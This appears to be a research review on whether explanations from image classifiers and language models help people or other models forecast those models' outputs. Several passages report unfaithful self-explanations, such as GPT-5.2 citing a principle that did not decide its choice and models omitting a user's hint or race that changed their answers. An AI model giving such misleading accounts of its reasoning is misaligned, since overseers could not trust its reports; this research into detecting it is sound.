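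### Explaining image classifiers

Explanations did better in some of the experiments in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). The experiments had 1,150 participants and tested six methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a classifier's output. In each of three short sessions, participants studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on seven new images. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw them only while studying, so the highlighting couldn't give away the answers. Participants could look back at the study examples during the test, so they had less to remember.

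The first classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. By the last session, people who had studied Grad-CAM heat maps forecast 84 per cent of its outputs correctly, compared with 63 per cent for people who had seen no explanations. This is one of the largest gains in the literature. The second classifier separated two families of leaves that non-experts struggle to tell apart. Three explanation methods helped significantly, but the gains were smaller. In the last session, people given the best of the three forecast 86 per cent of outputs correctly, compared with 79 per cent for people without explanations.

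The third classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method helped people predict its outputs. Colin and colleagues think this is because highlighting shows which parts of an image influence the model, but not which features of those parts matter. If a heat map highlights the snow in a photo of a husky, the viewer can guess the rule. If it highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model is responding to the ear's shape, size or colour. They also found that methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports their view.

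The researchers also checked whether the methods that helped people most also did best on a common intervention test, which erases the pixels that a method marks as most important. Scores on this test didn't predict which methods would help, and some of the least useful methods for the dog and leaf images scored among the best. With only six methods and three sets of images, this is limited evidence about explanations in general, but it suggests that a method can score well on the intervention test without helping people make better forecasts.

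### Why the gains are often small

Some of the studies were too small to detect a modest gain. Hase and Bansal's estimates had margins of error of about 8 to 13 points, so an explanation would have had to improve accuracy by roughly 11 to 19 points to have a four-in-five chance of producing a significant result. Their study therefore can't rule out useful gains for most of the methods, as they acknowledge. Arora and colleagues' margins were about 5 points, so they could have missed a gain of 2 or 3 points but probably not one of 10. Small sample size is less likely to explain the result on foxes, where all six methods scored at or below the baseline overall.

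Small studies can also make explanations look better than they are. *INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets users question a text classifier and get several kinds of explanation in conversation. Participants correctly forecast 84 to 95 per cent of outputs, depending on the kind of explanation. But only six people took part, four of them co-authors of the paper, and nobody made forecasts without explanations. Two of the three classifiers were right 72 and 81 per cent of the time, so participants could often have forecast their outputs by working out the right answer from the text.

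The choice of test inputs can also leave little room for explanations to improve people's predictions. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a test with 20 texts from each of two datasets, chosen so that the models were 80 to 90 per cent accurate on them. Anyone who could work out the correct labels could therefore predict the models' outputs about 80 to 90 per cent of the time without an explanation.

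Another possible reason is that many explanations leave out what people need to predict the model's verdict. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the model judged a review of a "bittersweet" film to be positive, and Anchor's explanation was that this word nearly guaranteed a positive verdict. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made other changes, and the verdict flipped. Anchor's explanation may have been true, but it didn't apply to reviews without the word "bittersweet". LIME gave small weights to all the words that had changed, which wrongly suggested that the verdict would stay the same. Only 7 of the 13 forecasts people made for this review after seeing explanations were correct.

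In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wrong explanations by controlling how wrong they were. They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked them to forecast whether a simulated AI would put each one in class A or class B. The AI classified each line by one section, which contained an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made this section hard to find. For some participants, a heat map highlighted the section. For others, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it only partly overlapped the section. Everyone had 20 practice rounds with feedback before the 20 test rounds.

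| Overlap with the right section | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's forecasts were clearly worse with inaccurate highlighting than with accurate highlighting. But every participant saw a heat map, so the study can't show whether the worst heat maps misled people or just didn't help.

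The same study also provides some of the best evidence that people struggle to use even correct explanations. With perfect highlighting, 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test rounds right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the study described only the highlighting, not any feature of the line underneath. Some participants also forecast well without understanding the rule. Of the 23 who did well with perfect highlighting, 9 described the wrong rule and 2 reported no pattern.

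As in Hase and Bansal's study, people's own judgments were a poor guide to how well they could forecast the AI's behaviour. In the group with the least accurate highlighting, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's forecasts were close to chance. Ratings correlated with forecasting accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, and then only modestly (0.28 to 0.43).

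People also have trouble applying explanations they can see. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, studied 340 people who forecast a neural network's judgments of wines or mushrooms. All of them had passed a comprehension check that excluded 300 others. Some saw a small decision tree that imitated the network, some saw a list of weights, and some saw a mixture of the two. The researchers chose test cases on which each explanation agreed with the network 90 per cent of the time, so anyone who applied one perfectly would have been 90 per cent accurate. People who saw the tree averaged 79 per cent on mushrooms and 75 per cent on wine, while those who saw the weights averaged 66 per cent on mushrooms.

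When Bin Rawshan and colleagues hid the trees, accuracy fell to 64 per cent on both tasks. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, and on the wine task, people who had learned the weights did better from memory (72 per cent) than those who had learned the tree. The researchers conclude that rules are harder to remember than weights, and that the better format depends on the data. Every group saw an explanation, so the study compares the formats but doesn't measure how much either one helped.

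The experiments don't support a single reason for the weak results. Many are inconclusive because their samples were small, but people in larger studies have also failed to predict the classifier, even when the explanations were entirely correct. Explanations seem to help most when they point to something simple that people wouldn't otherwise have noticed, such as the snow behind a husky. They help less when people have to work out what the highlighted feature means or combine many small influences in their heads.

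### Forecasting a model without catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants to test whether people who can forecast a model are also better at correcting it. The model predicted apartment prices, so it wasn't a classifier, and its own formula served as the explanation.

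In the first experiment, participants saw facts about New York apartments, forecast the model's price, saw that price and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or didn't. The researchers matched the two models so that their rounded prices were the same for all the ordinary apartments in the test. People who saw the two-feature formula made the best forecasts, while those who saw the eight-feature formula made worse forecasts than people who saw no formula.

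The test ended with two unusual apartments, one of which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the model's price was far too high. Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting this error, and they stayed closer to the model's price than others did. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every apartment's price before they knew anything about the model. Unlike in the earlier experiments, people who later saw the formula corrected the model's errors about as well as those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details of the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment in the earlier experiments. Another possibility was that people who accurately forecast the model's high price had then stuck too closely to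 that forecast.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers removed the forecasting step and warned some participants on screen that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the formula again corrected the model's price less than those who didn't, so sticking to their own forecasts can't fully explain the effect. The warning led people to correct the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The researchers suggest training a second model to spot unusual cases and alert the user, and asking people for their own estimate before they see the model's.

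## Do language models' explanations of themselves help others predict them?

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, so readers don't have to interpret highlighted parts of an image or add up a list of weights. But the first tests of these self-explanations, in 2023, had discouraging results. Later tests have mostly found that self-explanations help other language models make better forecasts. The evidence that they help people is much weaker, and on some tasks self-explanations make forecasts worse.

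### Early tests

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. In StrategyQA, the models answered yes/no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" In the other task, they read a post with two replies and chose the reply that people would prefer. The models gave their reasons either before the answer, as a chain of thought, or after it. Online workers who had passed a qualifying test made the forecasts for the factual questions, and GPT-4 made them for the replies. The table shows the explanations' precision, which is the share of forecasts that were right.

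| Target model | Reasons given | Factual questions | Choice of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Before the answer | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | After the answer | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | Before the answer | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 | After the answer | 83.9% | 91.5% |

Chen and colleagues considered these scores low for tasks with only two possible answers. But without a baseline, we can't tell from the scores whether the explanations helped. The scores for replies are especially hard to interpret, because GPT-4 may be good at guessing which reply GPT-4 prefers, regardless of the explanation.

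In the table, GPT-4's explanations were about 6 points more precise than GPT-3.5's. Chen and colleagues expected reasons written before the answer to be more precise than reasons written after it, since the earlier reasons are part of the model's input when it answers, but they found no clear difference. Being good at a task evidently doesn't guarantee good explanations of it, since the models were better at the factual questions than at choosing replies (76 per cent correct against 67), yet their explanations of the factual answers were less precise.

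People also rated how plausible the explanations were, based on their factual correctness and logic. Each question had four explanations, one for each row of the table, and Chen and colleagues checked whether the more plausible ones were also more precise. Plausibility and precision had a correlation of only 0.01 to 0.02, while different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38. Each precision score was based on only about six usable test questions, so noise could have hidden a weak relationship, but a strong one seems unlikely. Chen and colleagues warn that training models to write explanations people approve of may therefore not make the explanations more useful for predicting behaviour.

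Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) included the missing comparison in *ALMANACS*, a benchmark of yes/no questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and power seeking. They avoided questions with objectively right answers, because a predictor could forecast a competent model's answers to those without learning anything about the model.

Each question comes from a template, a short scenario with five blanks and 15 possible phrases for each blank. The training questions use only some of the phrases, while the test questions include new combinations and phrases that never appear in training. Mills and colleagues introduced this distribution shift so that a predictor couldn't succeed just by averaging the answers to similar questions. For each topic, they also kept only the 15 templates on which simple methods generalized worst.

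The targets were two small open models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. For each test question, GPT-4 received the ten most similar training questions with the target model's answers, either alone or with explanations. It then estimated the probability that the target model would answer yes. GPT-4 never received an explanation of the test answer, so the explanations could not leak that answer.

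Mills and colleagues mainly scored the forecasts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the model says yes with probability y and the forecast is f, then:

error = y × log(y ÷ f) + (1 − y) × log((1 − y) ÷ (1 − f))

A perfect forecast has an error of zero. If a model answers yes 80 per cent of the time, a forecast of 60 per cent has an error of about 0.09, using natural logarithms.

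| Explanations shown to GPT-4 | Average error, 3-billion-parameter model | Average error, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The model's own reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Influential words, from attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Influential words, from integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No explanation method reliably made forecasts more accurate than giving no explanation. The larger model's own reasons made forecasts slightly worse on average, mostly because of the situational awareness topic, where the error rose from 0.12 to 0.27.

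Mills and colleagues tested whether the null result arose because GPT-4 couldn't use explanations. They had it forecast an artificial model that computed a weighted sum, and gave it explanations they knew to be true. A vague description of which blanks mattered most cut its error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. So GPT-4 could use a good explanation, although it had far more room to improve here than with the real models. Ten people who made forecasts for part of the benchmark also got no clear overall benefit from explanations, and they were less accurate than GPT-4 on almost every topic.

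### People gain confidence, models gain accuracy

In January 2026, Hong and Roth returned to StrategyQA, this time with a baseline. In the human part of the study, 28 volunteers forecast GPT-4's answers to seven altered versions of each of 50 questions, first without explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a net improvement of about 14 forecasts in 700. Chance or practice could explain a difference that small. The explanations did make people much more confident in their forecasts, raising their average rating from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

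The volunteers' written comments help explain this. Explanations were useful when they contained a rule that applied to the new question. In one, GPT-4 wrote that a school lunch programme gives free or cheap meals to eligible students, and a volunteer inferred that it wouldn't think many American students were guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but didn't settle the new question. When GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer took this as a sign that it would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of an explanation distracting people from a simpler and better guess.

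The two language models that acted as predictors seemed to gain far more. When they forecast answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 31 points and that of the stronger GPT-4.1 by about 15. But unlike the volunteers, the models could decline to forecast, and Hong and Roth counted this as an error. The table shows GPT-4.1's results when it read GPT-4's chains of thought, for four of the seven kinds of question.

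| How the question was altered | Forecasts attempted, without → with | Correct, out of all questions | Correct, out of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 wrote a related question | 76.8% → 91.9% | 66.0% → 80.9% | 86.0% → 88.1% |
| "All" became "some", or similar | 39.2% → 66.1% | 32.9% → 56.3% | 83.9% → 85.3% |
| An "if" clause changed the premise | 63.8% → 88.0% | 53.0% → 71.6% | 83.1% → 81.4% |
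| Supporting facts added | 96.3% → 96.7% | 82.2% → 83.2% | 85.3% → 86.0% |

GPT-4.1 improved mainly by attempting more forecasts, and its accuracy on those it attempted hardly changed. If the forecasts it declined to make were replaced with coin tosses, its accuracy on the questions GPT-4 wrote would rise from about 78 to 85 per cent, a gain of 7 points instead of 15. The gain could be smaller still, since a predictor that has to guess may do better than a coin toss.

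This also affects the comparison between kinds of question. Even without explanations, GPT-4.1 forecast nearly all the answers to questions with added facts, which may be why explanations seem to contribute little there. It declined most often when "all" became "some", so its score could improve most on those questions just from declining less. Hong and Roth conclude that the way testers alter questions is part of the evaluation and not a neutral choice. Their data suggest that the rule for declined forecasts matters just as much.

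### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

Mayne and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026, in which predictors had to forecast every answer. They tested 18 models from five families: Alibaba's Qwen 3, Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. In six of the seven datasets, the models judged whether people had heart disease or diabetes, whether breast cancer would return, whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned over $50,000 and whether a bank customer would take out a savings product. The seventh contained the dilemmas about self-driving cars. They gave each model 7,000 pairs of inputs across the seven datasets.

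Explanations from each of the 18 models improved the average accuracy of the five predictors, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG, the gain as a share of the largest gain possible, ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The table gives the results for ten of the models. Its last column shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | NSG | All five wrong |
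|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 6.3 | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 10.0 | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 7.5 | 26.8% | 8.8% |
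| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Even the most helpful explanations left almost two-thirds of the predictors' errors uncorrected. Randomness in the target models' answers accounts for some of these errors, but not most. The improvement is unlikely to come only from predictors working out the right answers, because the target models were often wrong. Qwen 3 32B, for example, averaged 55 per cent accuracy on the six datasets with known answers.

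Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect a different answer too often when the input changed. When the target model's answer stayed the same, predictors without explanations wrongly forecast a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time, depending on the predictor. With explanations, this fell to 12 to 20 per cent. Hong and Roth found a shift in the other direction. When GPT-4's original answer was wrong and a language model had written the new question, explanations made predictors 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to forecast that GPT-4 would repeat its original answer.

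NSG varied more between datasets than between most models. It averaged 42.8 per cent for diabetes but 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made forecasts worse. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7 per cent across all seven datasets but −30.4 per cent on the dilemmas, so its overall score was a poor guide to how useful its explanations of moral choices were.

Mayne and colleagues also tested two of the models on questions about social stereotypes, such as which of two people, a professor or a truck driver, is incompetent when the text doesn't say. NSG was 9.4 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, close to the average for the moral dilemmas. The reason for the low scores isn't clear, because both sets of questions involve social values but also differ from the medical and business data in other ways.

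### When explanations mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the forecast wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 6 to 15 per cent of cases, with the highest rates for the smallest models. The name may overstate the problem, because the measure includes cases where the predictors might have been wrong even without the explanation, and cases where the target model happened to give an answer it rarely gives.

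Some of the cases are hard to excuse, though. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect the same choice after the men and women swapped places, but GPT-5.2 then chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

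The GPT-5.2 explanation gave a reason that didn't determine the choice. Explanations can also leave out factors that affect a model's answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained its prediction of one person's income, it didn't mention race or marital status, but the prediction changed when those details changed.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether models hide socially sensitive reasons, as both examples might suggest, by checking which differences between two inputs made a highly misleading explanation more likely. In the income data, differences in education and occupation raised the risk, while differences in race, sex and age had almost no effect. In the breast cancer data, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to be highly misleading if the patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. They conclude that models mostly have trouble explaining how they use details relevant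 to the task, and aren't trying to conceal bias. The income data fit this conclusion well, but the low scores on moral dilemmas and stereotypes leave the question open for other subjects.

A model's stated confidence may indicate how much its explanation will help predictors. Mayne and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points when confidence was high, 10.2 when it was medium and 4.5 when it was low. The pattern was stronger for some models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, with gains of 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium. But high confidence did not indicate that the answer was correct. The models were right 57 per cent of the time when confidence was high and 68 per cent in the few cases when it was low.

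### Does size help?

Bigger models explained themselves better in some families but not others. Among the six Qwen 3 models, NSG rose with each increase in size, from 11.0 to 35.6 per cent. Gemma 3 improved sharply from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters, then levelled off. The 4-billion-parameter model had the highest NSG of all 18 models, at 36.5 per cent. The commercial models showed no clear trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the more capable Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size makes little difference above a modest level of ability.

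Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 more time to reason raised its score slightly, and doing the same for GPT-5.2 made no clear difference. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users helped predictors more than the full chains of thought, which were over five times as long. Predictors may have trouble finding the reasons that matter in a long chain of thought.

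*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a more consistent benefit from size, but with a different test. Models explained a decision by editing the input to try to change the decision, and the researchers checked whether it changed. Larger models succeeded more often. A prompt that guided models with a rationale made their edits look more like human reasoning but work less well. As in Chen and colleagues' study, more convincing explanations weren't more accurate.

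### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because their predictors had different amounts of information before seeing an explanation. In ALMANACS, GPT-4 had already seen ten of the target model's answers to similar questions, so an explanation could help only by adding something GPT-4 couldn't infer from those. Mayne and colleagues' predictors had seen only one answer. It is hard to tell from one answer which details of a patient mattered, so an explanation can add more.

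The test inputs also differed in how closely they resembled the originals. Mayne and colleagues' patients differed in at most two features, and an explanation that identified the decisive features was often enough to make the forecast. ALMANACS included phrases that the explained examples didn't contain, and an explanation of one scenario needn't cover a phrase from another. Some of Hong and Roth's questions changed the situation entirely. In one case, the target model said Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace bowling pins because their shape and weight are wrong and the game would damage them. The follow-up asked about Oscars modified to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. The explanation doesn't make clear whether the model would still say no because of the risk of damage.

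The subject matter may be just as important. A medical record lists all the facts the model has about the patient, so the explanation only has to identify which ones mattered and how. Answers in StrategyQA, by contrast, depend on facts the question doesn't mention. ALMANACS has many questions about ethics and values, and Mayne and colleagues also found little benefit on the most similar dataset they tested, which consists of moral dilemmas. The two studies therefore contradict each other less than their overall results suggest.

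Newer models probably explain themselves better, but it's hard to tell by how much. The ALMANACS models were small even for 2023, yet Gemma 3 4B is only slightly larger than one of them and did very well in the later test. Training may matter more than size. Mayne and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3, an open model, saved at different stages of training. NSG rose during the later stages, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, and reached 34.3 per cent for the largest version. The two studies used different target models, so nobody can separate the effect of better models from the effect of an easier test.

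### Newer models and harder cases

Two later studies from 2026 found that the problem persists in newer models. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* tested mid-sized Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models on multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as the user saying they like one of the options. On questions where the hint had changed the model's answer, NSG was −8 per cent for Qwen3.5 9B, which could be chance, and −19 per cent for Gemma 4 12B, which probably wasn't.

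The models rarely named the hint as a reason. Their scores for naming it, adjusted for answers that changed by chance, were 23 and 12 per cent. A predictor who reads only a sensible argument about the subject can't tell that the user's remark decided the answer. The researchers designed these questions as a worst case, but users often express opinions when they ask for advice. On the stereotype questions, where the researchers didn't select for a known influence, NSG ranged from about 1 to 10 per cent across three models.

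Karvonen and colleagues studied surprising behaviour in response to a wide range of prompts, many from real conversations. Even after they trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to explain such behaviour, the models' explanations helped only weaker predictors. The explanations misled stronger predictors because they confidently named specific changes to the prompt that would alter the behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. This test was harder than Mayne and colleagues' because the predictors could already read the whole conversation, the behaviour had been selected for being unusual, and even the false claims about its causes were ones that an investigating model had found plausible enough to test. None of these studies tested explanations from the strongest models available in late 2026.

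Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is an average, which may not be enough for uses where a single misleading explanation could do serious harm. Most of their evidence comes from yes/no judgments on tables of data, and the models occasionally showed signs of detecting that they were being tested. The tasks also gave the models no obvious incentive to misrepresent how they decided. A model's explanations may help predict its judgments of heart patients but be much less reliable when it has an incentive to hide its reasons.

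## Is the gain due to information about the model?

An explanation can improve a predictor's forecasts even if the predictor doesn't learn how the target model decides. The explanation may state the model's output, or it may contain facts that help the predictor work out the right answer. Researchers try to separate these causes by changing what the predictor sees, who writes the explanation, or who makes the forecast.

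### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation such as "approved, because the applicant earns enough" tells the reader the output but not how much income is enough. This is called *leakage*. To correct for it, Hase and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, to forecast outputs from the input alone, the explanation alone, or both. If T5 got an output right from the explanation alone, they counted that explanation as leaking. They then worked out the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averaged the two. The result is the *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS) score:

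LAS = (gain on leaking explanations + gain on non-leaking explanations) ÷ 2

Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak. On those 90, the predictor gets 60 outputs right from the input alone and all 90 right with the explanation, a gain of 33.3 points. On the other 10, it gets 7 right without the explanation and 4 with it, a loss of 30 points. Overall accuracy rises from 67 to 94 per cent, a gain of 27 points, but LAS is only (33.3 − 30) ÷ 2, or about 1.7 points.

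Hase and colleagues scored explanations written by people and by several T5-based systems on two tasks. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open another, and to answer multiple-choice questions about common sense.

| Source of the explanations | Sentence pairs: accuracy with explanation | Sentence pairs: LAS | Common sense: accuracy with explanation | Common sense: LAS |
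|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Model that explains the answer it has chosen | 99.97% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Model that explains without seeing its answer | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |
| Model that argues for every option, then chooses | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |

On the common-sense questions, the explanations with the highest accuracy had a LAS indistinguishable from zero. Ranking by accuracy alone would have put them above the explanations people wrote.

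The adjustment has weaknesses. People's explanations leaked about 97 per cent of the time on the sentence pairs, so the remaining 3 per cent determined half of their score. LAS also limits the credit for leakage without removing it. In the example above, the 90 leaking explanations would still get their 33.3 points even if they only stated the output. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since a good explanation will usually make the answer obvious. But when they asked online workers to rate explanations, leakage was the best predictor of a high rating, and ratings didn't track the gain.

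A simpler solution is never to show the predictor an explanation of the output it has to forecast. Hase and Bansal's forward test did this with human predictors, and most later tests do too. This prevents explanations from directly stating the output, but they can still help the predictor in ways that have little to do with the target model.

### Predictors that solve the task themselves

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that describe a classifier in terms of *concepts*, patterns in its internal activity that ideally match something a person would recognise. The explanations described each concept by the words that activated it most. The predictor read which concepts mattered for each class, studied examples of the classifier's outputs, and then forecast its outputs on new texts that came without explanations.

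Scores from different datasets or predictors aren't comparable, so the researchers treated each combination of settings as a vote between methods and ranked each method by how many rivals it beat. With GPT-4o mini as the predictor, they ran 24,560 combinations for about $7, far more than any study with people could manage. The best method overall was non-negative matrix factorization, which represents the network's activity as a sum of parts that never cancel out. Singular value decomposition did better on several measures of the concepts themselves but was less useful to the predictor.

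A follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the predictors were hardly using the explanations. In this study, predictors received only a description of the task and the names of the classes. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts by design, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent. The predictors scored above 70 per cent on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors without seeing any of its outputs. Apparently, many of the texts that confuse the classifiers also confuse language models.

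Adding concepts, highlighted words or written reasons changed few forecasts. In one test, the classifier sorted short biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons by profession. One method's concept for dentists had words like "teeth" and "dentistry". Another method's concept was about scholarship and professors, and counted against the person being a dentist. Predictors scored 71.2 per cent with either method. Telling the predictor to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most with closely related emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where predictors did worse on their own.

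Both studies also tried replacing the class names with labels like "Class 0" and "Class 1", so that predictors couldn't just classify the texts themselves. But an explanation can then help by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this in the 2026 study with a mock explanation that only linked each label to its class name, such as "Class 0" to "surgeon". It beat every real concept method, though it contained no information about how the classifier makes its predictions. They recommend including a baseline like this in any test with hidden class names, and choosing extra inputs that the target model gets wrong.

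### Reasoning that works for other models too

Explanations can also help by supplying facts. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares six kinds of explanation for three small language models, using pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5 mini is the predictor. For some explanations, the researchers removed parts of the passage to find the sentence or word that most influenced the model's answer to the first question, then inserted it into a template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of forecasts that exactly matched the target model's answer.

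| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by GPT-4o mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Reason written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

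Randomly chosen sentences raised the score for Llama by 4.5 points, so about a quarter of the gain from influential sentences might have come from seeing any sentence at all. The researchers tested the written reasoning by giving the predictor one model's reasoning and having it forecast another model's answers.

| Author of the reasoning | Gain in forecasts of Llama | Gain in forecasts of Mistral | Gain in forecasts of Qwen |
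|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Comparing the figures within each column keeps the target model fixed. A model's own reasoning then adds only 3.1 points more than the other models' reasoning for Llama, 1.5 for Mistral and 1.3 for Qwen. Roughly nine-tenths of the gain remains when a different model writes the reasoning. The researchers also conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task. They point out that Llama's reasoning adds 24.0 points to forecasts of Llama but an average of only 18.2 to forecasts of the other two. That comparison is less fair because the target models differ, and forecasts of Mistral improve least whichever model wrote the reasoning.

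Much of that information may just be the content of the passage. The researchers say the predictor saw the passage, but the prompts they print contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If they used the prompts as printed, the predictor was forecasting answers about a text it couldn't read, and any explanation that quoted the text would help. This would explain why whole sentences helped so much more than single words, but not why the reworded evidence helped so little.

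One of the two pieces of reasoning the researchers print as examples also seems to directly answer the second question, which was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the reasoning, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. Given this reasoning, the predictor changed its forecast from 1890 to "no answer", which was correct. The reasoning was supposed to explain the answer to the first question, which the researchers don't print. That question may have been about the same non-existent office, since the dataset includes trick questions of this kind, or the reasoning may have been matched to the wrong question. In either case, the forecast improved because the reasoning contained the answer to the second question.

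The other example shows the reverse. The second question was who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür, and the target model answered El Temür. The reasoning described El Temür as the supposed killer of a different man, and the predictor changed a correct forecast to "no answer".

The researchers' only comment on leakage is that it is less likely to explain the whole effect, because the reasoning also helped when they used it to train another model (an experiment described at the end of this section).

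### Another model's explanation of the same answer

Mayne and colleagues did a stricter swap, replacing each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. If the answers had not matched, a replacement could do badly just because it argued for a different answer. They used the three strongest models from each family and predictors from other families.

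| Target models | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better than other models' explanations in every family, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. But the other models' explanations still provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit, about the same share as in the reading test.

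One case shows where the rest of the gain can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave a company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time there, while Claude's mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers switched to an employee who had more education and had worked there longer, GPT-5.2 changed its prediction and Claude didn't. All five predictors forecast each model's response correctly when given that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

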